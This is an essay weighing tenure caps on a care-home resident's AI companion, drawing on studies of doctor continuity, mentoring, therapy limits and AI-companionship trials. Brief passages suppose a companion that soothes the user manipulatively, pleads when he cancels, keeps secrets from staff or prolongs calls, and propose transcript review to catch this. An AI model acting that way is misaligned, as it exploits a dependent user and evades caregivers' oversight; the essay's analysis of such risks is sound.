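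The main difference from Denmark is that most of the American patients then relied more on specialists they already knew. Rosenbaum reports that only 23% formed a relationship with a new primary-care doctor. Sabety compares this to an elderly person who has one friend for the theatre, another for dinner and another for walks. When the theatre friend moves away, she sees more of the other two and goes to fewer shows.

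A related analysis, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, compared 170,000 patients whose doctors had left with 190,000 whose doctors had stayed. In the first year, those who had lost their doctor made 18% fewer primary-care visits and 6% more visits to specialists. The drop in primary-care visits was larger, at 21.5%, when the doctor had worked alone, according to Physician's Weekly.

A shortage of doctors does not seem to fully explain the harm, because patients did worse in areas with more primary-care doctors. Whether patients already knew somebody else at the clinic mattered more. In an earlier version of the work, *Essays on the Institutional Design of Health Care Markets*, Sabety (2020) found the most harm when the whole clinic closed when the doctor left. Harm was slightly less where the clinic stayed open but each doctor saw only their own patients. Where the clinic worked as a team,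 the harm was small and statistically insignificant, although patients still used primary care less than before.

Like the midwifery trials, this is a reason to introduce the widower to a second companion, or better still a regular human visitor, well before Nell's last evening.

Even in Denmark, where access is guaranteed and records are transferred, a badly timed change can do harm. Freget compared Danish mothers whose practice closed in the nine months after conception with mothers whose practice closed in the nine months before. Closures during pregnancy led to more babies who were small for their gestational age, and the effect on birth weight was greatest when the practice closed in the last trimester. A cap set by the calendar could end the widower's calls in the month of his wife's anniversary, or in the week he comes home from hospital.

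### What mentoring adds

Doctors treat illness, so we can learn little about companionship from their patients' records. The closest human equivalent of an assigned companion is a volunteer mentor. Big Brothers Big Sisters, an American charity, pairs young people with adults who spend a few hours with them most weeks, talking and doing things together.

Grossman and Rhodes (2002), in *The Test of Time*, used data from a trial of 1,138 young people, most of them aged 11 to 13, who had applied for a mentor. The trial randomly assigned them either to be offered a mentor straight away or to join a waiting list. Researchers interviewed them at the start and again 18 months later, by which time 378 of those offered a mentor had got one.

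Grossman and Rhodes grouped the mentored young people by how long their match had lasted and compared each group with those on the waiting list. Young people whose match had lasted at least a year reported higher self-worth, more confidence at school, better relationships with their parents and less use of drugs and alcohol. Shorter matches brought fewer benefits. When a match had ended within three months, self-worth and confidence in schoolwork had fallen, but only 6% of matches, or about 23 young people, were in this group.

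Chance decided who was offered a mentor, but it did not decide how long the mentor stayed. Matches with 13- to 16-year-olds were 65% more likely to break up in any given month than matches with younger children, and matches with young people who had suffered abuse were 53% more likely to. Volunteers often left because they felt overwhelmed or unappreciated. A child who was already struggling was therefore more likely both to lose the mentor and to do badly afterwards, whether or not the loss did any harm. (Not every ending begins with the child. MENTOR (2026) reports research in which trouble between the mentor and the child's caregiver was a major reason for mentors to leave.)

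To correct for this, Grossman and Rhodes predicted the length of each match from whether the child had moved house or come to live in a two-parent family, since either could make the child ineligible and end the match. They then used the predicted length in place of the real one. Matches of a year or more still showed the most benefits. The fall in self-worth after short matches no longer appeared, and the only significant harm left was more drinking among children whose matches had lasted less than six months.

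The correction is weak for short matches, because predicted and actual length had a correlation of only 0.02 among matches of under six months. Moving house or gaining a step-parent can also affect a child's mood and schoolwork directly, and the method is only valid if they don't. There is fairly good evidence that long matches help, but the evidence that short ones harm depends largely on those 23 young people.

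### A second mentor

*The Test of Time in School-Based Mentoring* (Grossman, Chan and colleagues, 2011) is the closest thing to a test of rotation, because it examines what happens when a programme replaces a lost mentor. The study covered 1,139 pupils in 71 schools, again randomly assigned to a mentor or a waiting list. At the end of the school year, teachers rated each pupil's academic performance from 1 to 5. The table compares three groups of mentored pupils with the waiting list.

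| What happened to the first match | Pupils | Average weeks of mentoring | Difference in rating, simple comparison | Difference in rating, corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still going | 364 | 22.9 | +0.14 | +0.47 |
| Ended, no second mentor | 106 | 16.8 | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Ended, second mentor | 56 | 24.8 | +0.03 (not significant) | −1.63 |

The pupils in the bottom row had the most weeks of mentoring, but they gained nothing in the simple comparison and did far worse than pupils on the waiting list in the corrected one. This suggests that the amount of mentoring was not all that mattered. Grossman and colleagues suggest that a quick replacement gave pupils too little time to make sense of the first ending, or that the new mentor drew attention to a loss they would have preferred not to dwell on. They criticise a "placeholder mentality"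 in some programmes, which treat getting a child off the waiting list as the goal and mentors as more or less interchangeable.

The true effect is unlikely to be as large as the estimated −1.63. The re-matched pupils started the year with an average rating of 2.46, and the lowest possible rating is 1. An effect of that size would put their average below 1 unless the waiting-list pupils improved a good deal. The estimate comes from 56 pupils, and its confidence interval runs from −3.03 to −0.23.

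The correction also relies on differences between the ten agencies in how well they kept and replaced mentors. An agency that lost many mentors may have been worse in other ways too, which would make re-matching look worse. The attendance results are also odd, because after correction only one of the three groups skipped school less, and that group had lost a mentor and not been given another. It is safer to conclude that a second mentor did not make up for losing the first than that re-matching did harm.

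For the widower, the quick re-match would mean Tom ringing at the usual time on the evening after Nell's last call. The mentoring results give some reason to doubt that this would comfort him. But he is not a child, and an evening with nobody to talk to may be harder on him than on a twelve-year-old with a family at home.

### Notice, handover and the reason for the change

Danish and American patients both lost a doctor they had not chosen to leave. The Danish patients got a new doctor, who had their records and usually took on many of the same practice's patients. Most of the Americans did not form a relationship with a new doctor. Handover therefore probably explains part of the difference in results, but the studies also measured different outcomes and covered different groups. Simonsen and colleagues did not report deaths, and their Danish sample covered all adults, while Sabety's patients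 were on Medicare.

There is less evidence on whether advance notice helps. Danish doctors did not have to tell patients that their practices were about to close, and most patients stayed until the end, so the closures can't show what good preparation would have added. In mentoring, Grossman and Rhodes thought that an ending might hurt less in programmes tied to the school year, because pupils would expect it. The later school study is consistent with this, since pupils who lost a mentor and got no replacement did no worse than those on the waiting list. However, the researchers point out that school mentoring is less personal and that they measured schoolwork rather than distress.

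Grossman and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effect of changing psychotherapist depends on preparation, the length of the earlier relationship, how the therapist manages the transfer, and how the patient explains the change. The patient's explanation is easy to overlook. Patients whose doctor retires at 68 can see why the doctor left. Children who lose a mentor often get no explanation, and some decide that they were at fault.

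Under a tenure cap, the widower loses Nell because they have had two years together, which is an unusual reason for a change. None of the closures or mentor losses happened because a relationship had lasted long enough, so they don't test the effect of a cap. He may accept the change if staff tell him about it at the start and can explain how it is meant to help him. If they can say only that two years seemed a sensible number, he has grounds to object.

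### A second AI to read the record

Much of the benefit in Denmark seems to have come from new doctors checking things that the old ones had stopped checking. If so, a care home could arrange such checks without changing the carer. For example, a second AI could read the widower's conversations with Nell every three months and look for anything Nell's replies had passed over. It might find that he has mentioned being thirsty and getting up at night since October, which could be a sign of diabetes, or that he has not mentioned the card game since the spring. The second change is relevant to whether he has become dependent on Nell, and it is easy to miss from one evening to the next.

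The reviewer should use a different model from Nell's, or it may miss the same things she does. It should read the original conversations if the software has kept them, because Nell's notes contain only what the software selected. It should report to a nurse rather than to Nell, since a nurse can test the widower's blood sugar. The widower should know about the review and be able to refuse it, because he may have told Nell things he would not tell the staff.

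Reading a record still reveals less than meeting the person. The Danish doctors could examine their patients and ask new questions, and people sometimes tell a stranger what they have kept from a friend. A reviewing AI has only what the widower chose to tell Nell. A nurse he doesn't know could learn some of what he left out by sitting down with him twice a year to go through the reviewer's list, and he could keep ringing Nell after supper.

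## How do clinicians limit attachment?

A nurse who met with the widower twice a year would have to follow professional rules about how close she may get to him. Therapists, doctors and social workers have similar rules, because patients often grow attached to the people who look after them. Most of these rules restrict what the professional does, and they place few limits on how strongly the patient may feel or how many years the two may know each other.

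### Crossings and violations

In *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), the American psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard distinguished boundary crossings from boundary violations, which lawyers and licensing boards tended to confuse. "Boundary crossing" is a neutral term for a departure from the usual limits of the professional role. A boundary violation is a crossing that harms the patient. Judging whether a crossing is a violation requires knowing the patient and the circumstances.

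Gutheil and Gabbard describe a woman in long-term therapy who had struggled for years with infertility. She adopted a child, and two years later unexpectedly conceived and gave birth. Her therapist sent flowers to the hospital. Gutheil and Gabbard class the gift as a boundary crossing, and think it was the right thing to do.

In another example, a client began to cry and her therapist offered her tissues in a hand-tooled leather case, then impulsively told her to keep the case. The therapist later realized in supervision that the gift had been an unconscious bribe, meant to head off the anger she sensed beneath the client's sorrow. Gutheil and Gabbard call this a violation because it put the client under an unspoken obligation. Unlike the flowers, which marked an event in the patient's life, the leather case served to protect the therapist from the client's anger.

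Small crossings can also lead to bigger ones. A therapist who was pouring himself coffee felt he had to offer his patient some, and she brought doughnuts to the next session. Gutheil and Gabbard report that sexual misconduct usually starts with relatively minor violations, although not every crossing or violation leads to it. Their later paper, *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings*, describes an overreaction to such warnings, in which some clinicians became so rigid and defensive that their patients may have received worse treatment. Kroll (2001) likewise argues that the profession has stretched the concept of boundaries too far to be useful.

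Gutheil and Gabbard discuss boundaries under nine headings. One is time, by which they mean the timing of sessions. In their example of a violation, a psychiatrist held sessions with a hospital patient from two to six in the morning, and the relationship eventually became sexual. A fixed finishing time can reassure patients, because they know they will have to stay with a painful subject only until the hour is up. Gutheil and Gabbard do not raise the number of years in therapy as a problem. When they mention a patient who tries to hug the therapist at the end of seven years of successful therapy, they are concerned with how the therapist should respond.

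### Too close and too distant

Nursing regulators think about closeness as a range with a danger at each end. *A Nurse's Guide to Professional Boundaries*, from the US National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), puts the therapeutic relationship between over-involvement and under-involvement. Over-involvement includes boundary crossings, violations and sexual misconduct, and under-involvement includes disinterest, neglect and abandoning the patient. The guide draws no definite line between the zones. *Understanding boundaries*, from British Columbia's nursing regulator (BCCNM), adds that clients can be harmed at either end.

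Advocates of a tenure cap worry about over-involvement, but a cap can push care too far toward the other end of the continuum. If the care home takes Nell away from the widower while he still needs the company, and puts nothing in her place, it replaces the danger of over-involvement with that of under-involvement.

The NCSBN guide also lists warning signs for nurses to look for in themselves, including keeping secrets with a patient, believing that nobody else truly understands him, spending more time with him than his care requires, and speaking badly of colleagues in front of him. A nurse could show all of these signs after two weeks with a patient, or none after ten years. If the regulators have chosen the right signs, checking for them is a better way to detect attachment than relying on how long the nurse has cared for the patient.

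### What the codes require at the end

Professional codes give more detail about ending a professional relationship than about how long it should last. In the United States, the American Psychological Association's code covers endings in standard 10.10, and the National Association of Social Workers' code covers them in *1. Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*. The American Medical Association's *1.1.5 Terminating a Patient-Physician Relationship* (2022) covers them for American doctors, and the General Medical Council's *Ending your professional relationship with a patient* covers them for British ones.

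| Code | Grounds for ending | What the professional must do |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists (APA, standard 10.10) | The client no longer needs the service, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it; the psychologist may also stop if threatened | Offer counselling about the ending and suggest other providers, unless the client or the insurer makes this impossible |
| Social workers (NASW) | The service is no longer required, or no longer serves the client's needs or interests | Give prompt notice and seek a transfer, a referral or continued service, according to the client's needs and preferences |
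| American doctors (AMA) | No list of grounds | Warn at the outset of any foreseeable break in care, give enough notice for the patient to find another doctor, and help with the transfer |
| British doctors (GMC) | Trust has broken down so far that good care is impossible, or the service is closing or moving | Explain the reasons, try to repair the relationship first, arrange continuing care for patients who cannot do so themselves, and pass on records without delay |

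Neither these codes nor the nurses' guide limits how long a clinician may work with one person. The psychologists' code does have a two-year rule, but it applies after therapy ends. It bars a psychologist from a sexual relationship with a former client for at least that long, and after that the psychologist must still show that there has been no exploitation.

A fixed term is compatible with the codes if the client knows about it from the start. Psychologists have to explain the expected course of therapy as early as feasible, and social workers have to state the period that a client's consent covers. A draft revision of the psychologists' code, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would let a psychologist end therapy before the client's condition calls for it, as long as the client first gets a consultation or a referral. It would also require psychologists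 to stop when continuing "may" harm the client, whereas the current code requires this when the client "is being harmed". The draft received more than 2,650 comments, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025), and the task force went back to revise it.

The codes mostly agree on how to end care. The professional stops when the care no longer helps, tells the client in good time, refers the client to someone else, and does not abandon a person who still needs care. British medicine is the exception on when to stop. The GMC says doctors should end a relationship only when trust has broken down, and not just because a patient is expensive to treat. This difference makes sense because a therapist usually treats a problem that may get better, whereas a GP's patient will sooner or later be ill with something else.

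Abandonment has a narrower meaning in these codes than in ordinary speech. In ASHA's *Issues in Ethics*, written for speech therapists and audiologists, it means stopping a service without arranging for a qualified replacement. NASW California's *Termination* warns that social workers who stop abruptly without making a referral may face a lawsuit or a complaint to the licensing board. Ending a relationship is therefore not an offence in itself, and a well-planned ending can be part of the treatment. ABPP's *Time to Say Goodbye* describes a six-step model that begins with setting a clear end date, taking into account the client's goals and outside constraints such as money.

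By these standards, the deployer could replace Nell with Tom without abandoning the widower, as long as it warned him first and gave Tom the notes with the widower's consent. A reset would be worse because, although the widower would still have a companion every evening, the deployer would have destroyed the kind of record that a doctor must hand on.

### Therapy with an end date

Some therapists set a limit in advance, and their experience is the nearest thing in clinical practice to a tenure cap. Sigmund Freud announced an end date to the patient known as the Wolf Man after a long analysis that seemed to have stalled. In his 1937 essay "Analysis Terminable and Interminable", Freud wrote that a deadline could work if the analyst timed it well, but that it might bring out some of the patient's difficulties while hiding others. The Wolf Man had needed more treatment later. Freud also warned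 that an analyst who names a date has to keep to it, because the patient will not believe a second one.

Freud argued in the same essay that analysis could not protect a patient against every future conflict, so the alternative of waiting for a complete cure might mean waiting forever. He treated stopping as a practical decision, which analyst and patient make when the patient is well enough to manage.

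James Mann, an American psychiatrist, used the deadline as a method of treatment. In 1962 he ran training at Boston University's psychiatry division, whose outpatient clinic had a growing waiting list and too few therapists. In *Time Limited Psychotherapy* (Mann, 1991), he recalls looking through the records and finding that many patients had been coming for a long time, some for years. Their therapists were trainees who moved to another service every six months, so each patient changed therapist twice a year.

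This rotation of therapists had not made the patients less dependent. They seemed to get on well with each new therapist, repeated much of the same material, and showed no strong reaction to losing the previous one. Mann wondered whether they had become attached to the clinic instead. He thought they could have continued indefinitely, with their dependent needs well satisfied but their real interests neglected.

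If Mann was right, a deployer that replaced the widower's companion every six months might shift his attachment from Nell to the service without weakening it. But the evidence is weak, because Mann relied on trainees' notes from one clinic, without a measure of dependence or a comparison group of patients who had kept the same therapist. Patients who took each loss calmly may have felt secure in the clinic, or they may have learned not to grow attached to therapists who would leave by summer.

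Mann limited therapy to twelve fifty-minute sessions after an initial evaluation, and the last date was settled at the start. The therapist chose one long-standing pain in how the patient felt about himself, and they worked only on that. Mann believed such pain came from separations the patient had never handled well. The approaching end of therapy gave the patient another separation to handle, this time with help. He also thought a vague end date encouraged patients to hope, as a child might, that therapy would eventually make up for everything, and that a definite date turned their attention back to the work of therapy.

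He selected patients partly by how they had coped with earlier losses, because the treatment required them to get involved quickly and let go just as quickly. He ruled out people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, who he thought needed a therapist indefinitely. Some strongly dependent patients refused the treatment, tried to prolong it or left early to avoid the ending, while others knew they were dependent and welcomed the challenge. He thought the method could suit patients whose dependence had grown through too much treatment from too many therapists.

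Mann's limit therefore depended on an assessment, an agreed purpose and the patient's consent. A two-year cap for every resident would have none of these. For the widower, the assessment might be the most useful part, since the staff would learn more about the risk of ending the calls from how he has coped with his wife's death than from the number of evenings he has spent on them.

### How many sessions are enough?

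If therapy stopped helping after a certain number of sessions, that number would be a natural limit. Howard and colleagues looked for such a number in 1986 by treating each session as a dose. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* (De Geest and Meganck, 2019) reports Howard and colleagues' finding that about 50% of patients had measurably improved by session 8 and about 75% by session 26.

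Howard's group used a probit model, as *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* explains, in which the benefit depends on the logarithm of the number of sessions. A curve of that type through the two published points is approximately:

P(n) = Φ(0.57 × ln(n/8))

Here P is the share of patients who have improved after n sessions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The formula gives 75% at 26 sessions and 86% at 52, so the second 26 sessions help only another 11 patients in every 100. A manager with a waiting list could reasonably conclude that the later sessions would do more good if they went to someone else.

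In a later review, Hansen, Lambert and Forman found less improvement in ordinary clinics, where patients averaged five sessions and only 20% improved. They concluded that a limit would have to be well above 20 sessions for more than half of patients to make a clinically significant gain.

The curve may flatten because patients who improve quickly leave early, rather than because therapy becomes less effective. Under the good-enough level model, people stay until they feel well enough and then leave. Suppose two patients each need to lose 12 points on a symptom scale. One loses 2 points a session and leaves after 6 sessions. The other loses half a point a session and leaves after 24. The average improvement is 1.25 points per session while both attend, and drops to 0.5 after the first patient leaves. On a graph, therapy appears to become less effective after session 6, although neither patient's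 progress slowed. A limit of 12 sessions would not affect the first patient but would stop the second halfway through treatment.

Two studies that De Geest and Meganck discuss fit this account. Patients who had fewer sessions improved faster, so the researchers took the number of sessions as a sign of how fast a person responds. They advised against giving everyone the same limit.

Clinicians still need a number of sessions to plan around. A Canadian guideline on depression, the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, suggests 12 to 16 for most patients, though it says the relationship between the number of sessions and improvement is unclear. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* objects that the trials offered 16 sessions, so they have shown only that people can do well with 16, not that they need that many.

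How often people attend therapy may matter more than how long they continue. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes a meta-analysis by Cuijpers and colleagues in which the number of sessions made little difference, and none after adjusting for other features of the studies. Going from one session a week to two, with the same total number of sessions, raised the effect by 0.45 standard deviations, a substantial gain. In another meta-analysis, *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis*, neither the number of weeks nor any other measure of dose predicted the outcome.

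All these studies measured recovery from an illness. The widower rings Nell because the evening is long, not to be less ill by session 26, and tomorrow's evening will be just as long. There may be no curve for calls like his, or there may be one that turns downward after some years. We can't tell which from the therapy research.

### Limits that somebody else imposes

In the United States, the companies that manage health insurance often decide how many therapy sessions they will pay for. In one survey, four out of five psychologists in independent practice said such limits interfered with their treatment. Cohen, Marecek and Gillham interviewed 18 therapists working under these plans, and more than two-thirds said that their lack of control over the length of treatment was an obstacle to its success. Therapy often ended before the client was ready, and therapists dealt with superficial problems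 because there was no time for anything else. Clients tended to assume that the number of sessions the company had approved would be enough to cure them.

Therapists have a stake in this question because limits reduce their income and freedom. In an early study by Johnson and Gelso, time-limited therapy did better on clients' own ratings and several psychological tests, but the counsellors preferred no limit. Perhaps clients were satisfied with feeling better soon, while counsellors hoped for deeper change. Whatever the reason, a therapist's feeling that it is too early to stop is not decisive evidence that it is.

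Some services set a session limit that can be extended after a review. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* examines one in which therapists routinely offered a limited number of sessions and had to agree any extra ones in clinical supervision, where a therapist discusses cases with another clinician. A care home could similarly use a two-year mark as the date by which somebody has to ask how the widower is getting on with Nell.

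### How far the comparison holds for an AI

The nurses' guide attributes violations to nurses confusing their own needs with their patients'. Nell has no private life, so the widower can't make up for anything missing from it. She won't borrow money from him, and any divorce she told him about would be fictional. But a model trained on users' approval could still act like the therapist with the leather case and soothe him whenever he is about to get angry.

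The deployer may earn more the longer the widower stays attached. A private therapist has a similar incentive, because she loses income when a client finishes. The professions deal with that temptation through duties. AMA's *Opinion 1.1.1 Patient-Physician Relationships* (2026) requires doctors to put patients' welfare above their own interests, and NASW bars social workers from exploiting clients for business purposes. Gutheil and Gabbard think the fee itself is useful, because it reminds both people that the relationship is work. On this view, a deployer may charge the widower for Nell but may not have her plead with him when he tries to cancel.

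Constant availability is a bigger change. A nurse's shift ends and a therapist has other patients, so human carers limit contact without having to think about it. Nell could talk to the widower at three every morning. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a dispute among therapists over phone calls between sessions. Some consider the calls necessary for patients with borderline personality disorder, who may panic because they cannot hold on to a comforting sense of the therapist when alone. Others think the calls undermine the treatment, and get patients to agree at the start to ring only in emergencies. Who is right depends partly on whether the therapy is meant to support the patient or to produce insight. Nell is there for support, so daily calls are not a violation in themselves. The home could still agree hours with the widower when he starts, which would be a session limit like the one a human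 carer's working day sets.

Nell most obviously lacks supervision, and a companion cannot be relied on to raise its own conduct with anyone. Gutheil and Gabbard recommend that clinicians routinely consult a respected colleague, and the therapist came to understand the leather case in supervision. The nurses' guide lists questions for judging a nurse's own crossing or a colleague's. They cover what the nurse intended, whether the crossing was in the patient's interest, whether she consulted a supervisor or colleague, and whether she documented it.

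Yet the conversations would be easier to supervise than therapy, which happens in private, so a supervisor usually hears about it from the therapist. If the software keeps transcripts, a reviewer with the widower's permission could check them against the nurses' warning signs. The reviewer could look for places where Nell promises to keep something from the staff, suggests that she understands him better than his daughter does, or finds reasons to prolong the call when he says goodnight. The second AI that reads his conversations for missed symptoms could look for these too.

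Someone also has to be accountable for the result. According to BCCNM, nurses are always responsible for the boundary, even when a patient wants more closeness. The APA draft would ask psychologists who help build conversational AI to make reasonable efforts to keep it in line with the code's principles, but many companions may have been built without a psychologist. For those, the duty has to fall on the deployer, because the widower cannot be expected to enforce limits on a relationship he depends on for company.

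Companionship also has no goal to mark its end. A client who came to therapy about panic attacks is finished once they stop, but there is no point at which the widower has had enough company. Nell's position is therefore more like a GP's or a care-home aide's than a therapist's, and the rule in general practice is to continue unless something has gone wrong. A fixed term on Mann's model would suit an AI that the home offers for a specific purpose, such as eight weeks of help with sleeping after a bereavement, provided the resident agrees and can cope with the ending.

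Open-ended company can never be complete, but the other half of the therapists' rule still applies, because staff can ask whether the calls are doing him good. If he has stopped going to the common room and the calls no longer cheer him, they meet the social workers' test for ending a service, however long he has known Nell. He would then be owed notice, an explanation and help finding other company, whether a person or a program has been answering the phone.

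## Does longer use of an AI make people dependent on it?

If attachment to an AI usually turned into dependence after some number of months, a tenure cap could end the relationship before then. Researchers have looked for such a change in trials lasting three to five weeks and in surveys that followed people for about a year. They have found good evidence that an AI's manner affects how attached people become, but very little that tenure does. However, the trials were all far shorter than the widower's two years with an AI.

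### A month with a warmer or a cooler AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one session with the AI and, about a month later, answered more questions.

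The researchers wanted precise control over how far the AI behaved like someone seeking a relationship. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can alter. As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and personal and the other formal and detached, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached replies more likely:

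h′ = h + λv

In this formula, h is the layer's original list, v is the steering vector, and λ sets the vector's strength. Each participant got one of five λ settings, from −1 to +1, for the whole trial. At the positive settings, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, the AI joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the person. At the negative, relationship-avoiding settings, it was more like a formal tool.

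Instructing the model in writing to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can persuade a model to drop its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models prompted with a persona shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, though at slightly stronger settings than the trial used.

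People were also randomly assigned either to discuss emotional and personal matters or to debate UK policy, and to use an AI that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the positive settings with the negative ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
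| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell 1.70 points a week across all settings |
| Sadness that the conversations had finished | +6.0 | Rose 1.92 points a week across all settings |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

The gap in engagement closed as people became less engaged with relationship-seeking AI and more engaged with relationship-avoiding AI. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on what people prefer in a single conversation, which is when a friendly manner appeals most.

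Sadness about finishing the week's conversations, by contrast, rose under all settings, and faster with relationship-seeking AI. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This rating, which the researchers call separation distress, was the trial's main measure of attachment.

People may give such answers without meaning much by them, so the researchers also tested behaviour. After the last session, they announced that the servers would shut down and let each person either say goodbye to the AI or leave straight away. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left straight away.

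Some of those goodbyes were probably politeness. In the single-session trial, where people had hardly had time to get attached, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which corresponds to roughly 28% of people. People were not randomly assigned between the trials, so the difference is only suggestive.

Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI brought no measurable gain in emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into a score for each. The AI changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). It did improve people's mood right after a conversation, but that effect shrank over the month.

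People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved and the people who discussed emotional matters had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than harmful.

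These results compare a warmer AI with a cooler one. Without Nell, the widower may spend the evening alone, and neither trial included a group in that position.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues explain the opposite trends with a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from a thing, and wanting is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much.

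To see how many participants fitted this pattern, the researchers estimated each person's trend in liking (how engaging and likeable they found the AI) and in wanting (separation distress). They then sorted people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed signals of "dependency formation". That figure is less alarming than it sounds. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have had both. The actual figure is lower, which means liking and wanting tended to move together. The researchers also counted any rise or fall, however slight.

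The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without)

The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25.0% of people with relationship-seeking AI fitted the profile, compared with 20.7% of people with relationship-avoiding AI. That difference of 4.3 percentage points is about one additional person fitting the profile for every 23 with the relationship-seeking AI. The figure was also one in 23 for emotional conversations compared with policy debates.

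By the same calculation, about 26.9% of people who had both the warmer AI and emotional conversations fitted the profile, compared with 17.8% of those who had neither. That is one extra person for every 11 who had both. If 110 care-home residents spent a month discussing their feelings with a relationship-seeking companion, about 30 would fit the profile, compared with about 20 if they had debated policy with a cooler one. This assumes that care-home residents respond like the British public, which is doubtful.

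"Harm" overstates what the profile measures. The trial could not show that anyone was dependent, because the researchers set how often everyone used the AI and paid them to use it. Someone could fit the profile and feel sad on the trial's last Friday, yet never use a chatbot again.

### Sadness in the final week

Kirk and colleagues report that the rise in separation distress over the month came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI.

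The wording of the question may explain this. On the first three Fridays, conversations that were "finished this week" would start again on Monday, but on the fourth Friday they were finished for good. Fitting a straight line to the scores can make such a jump look like a steady rise. If a person's score stayed level for three weeks and then rose by 6.4 points in the fourth, the best-fitting line would slope upwards by 1.92 points a week, the same as the average the researchers found.

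A month of use may have made people more attached, or the approaching end may have made them sadder about an attachment they had formed in the first week. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because no group reached the fourth week expecting to keep using the AI. The finding of wanting without liking has the same problem, because it relies on data from the same four Fridays. The difference between warmer and cooler AI is more reliable, because both groups faced the same ending.

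A tenure cap would make every user face losing their AI, and the distress this causes could be mistaken for dependence. Suppose the widower hears in March that Nell will stop in April, and a nurse then finds that he is more upset about losing Nell than he was at Christmas. She might conclude that he had become too attached and that the cap came just in time, when the cap itself had upset him. To learn how attached he was, staff would have to ask him before they announced the date.

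The goodbyes in the trial give the deployer some reason to be cautious about making Nell more distant towards the end so that he would miss the calls less. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version of the AI, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. The four-week trial ended there, so it doesn't show how long anyone's sadness lasted.

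### What people did when the trial was over

It comes closer to testing dependence to see whether people keep using a companion chatbot when nobody pays them to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing the *New York Times* word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group replied to a follow-up.

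Replika was much less habit-forming than word games in this trial. Of the Replika group, 14 people (22%) had kept chatting after the trial, and six were still doing so. Of the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing, and 26 were still playing.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking AI rated themselves more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The Replika result suggests that such intentions may not lead to much use. However, people who keep playing a daily word game are rarely dependent on it, so the comparison is about habit. The participants also had not sought a companion. The six still talking to Replika may have been more like the widower than the other 59 were, but six people are too few to study.

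Guingrich and Graziano found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends, usually for the better. An average over the whole group could therefore hide effects on people who badly want company.

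In a larger 2025 trial, Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly varied the topic and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, but these associations were small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06 in either direction.

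The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the changes over the month could have happened without one. Participants also chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, so long conversations may have made some of them lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have talked longer because they had more to talk about.

### Do companions make people lonely, or do lonely people choose companions?

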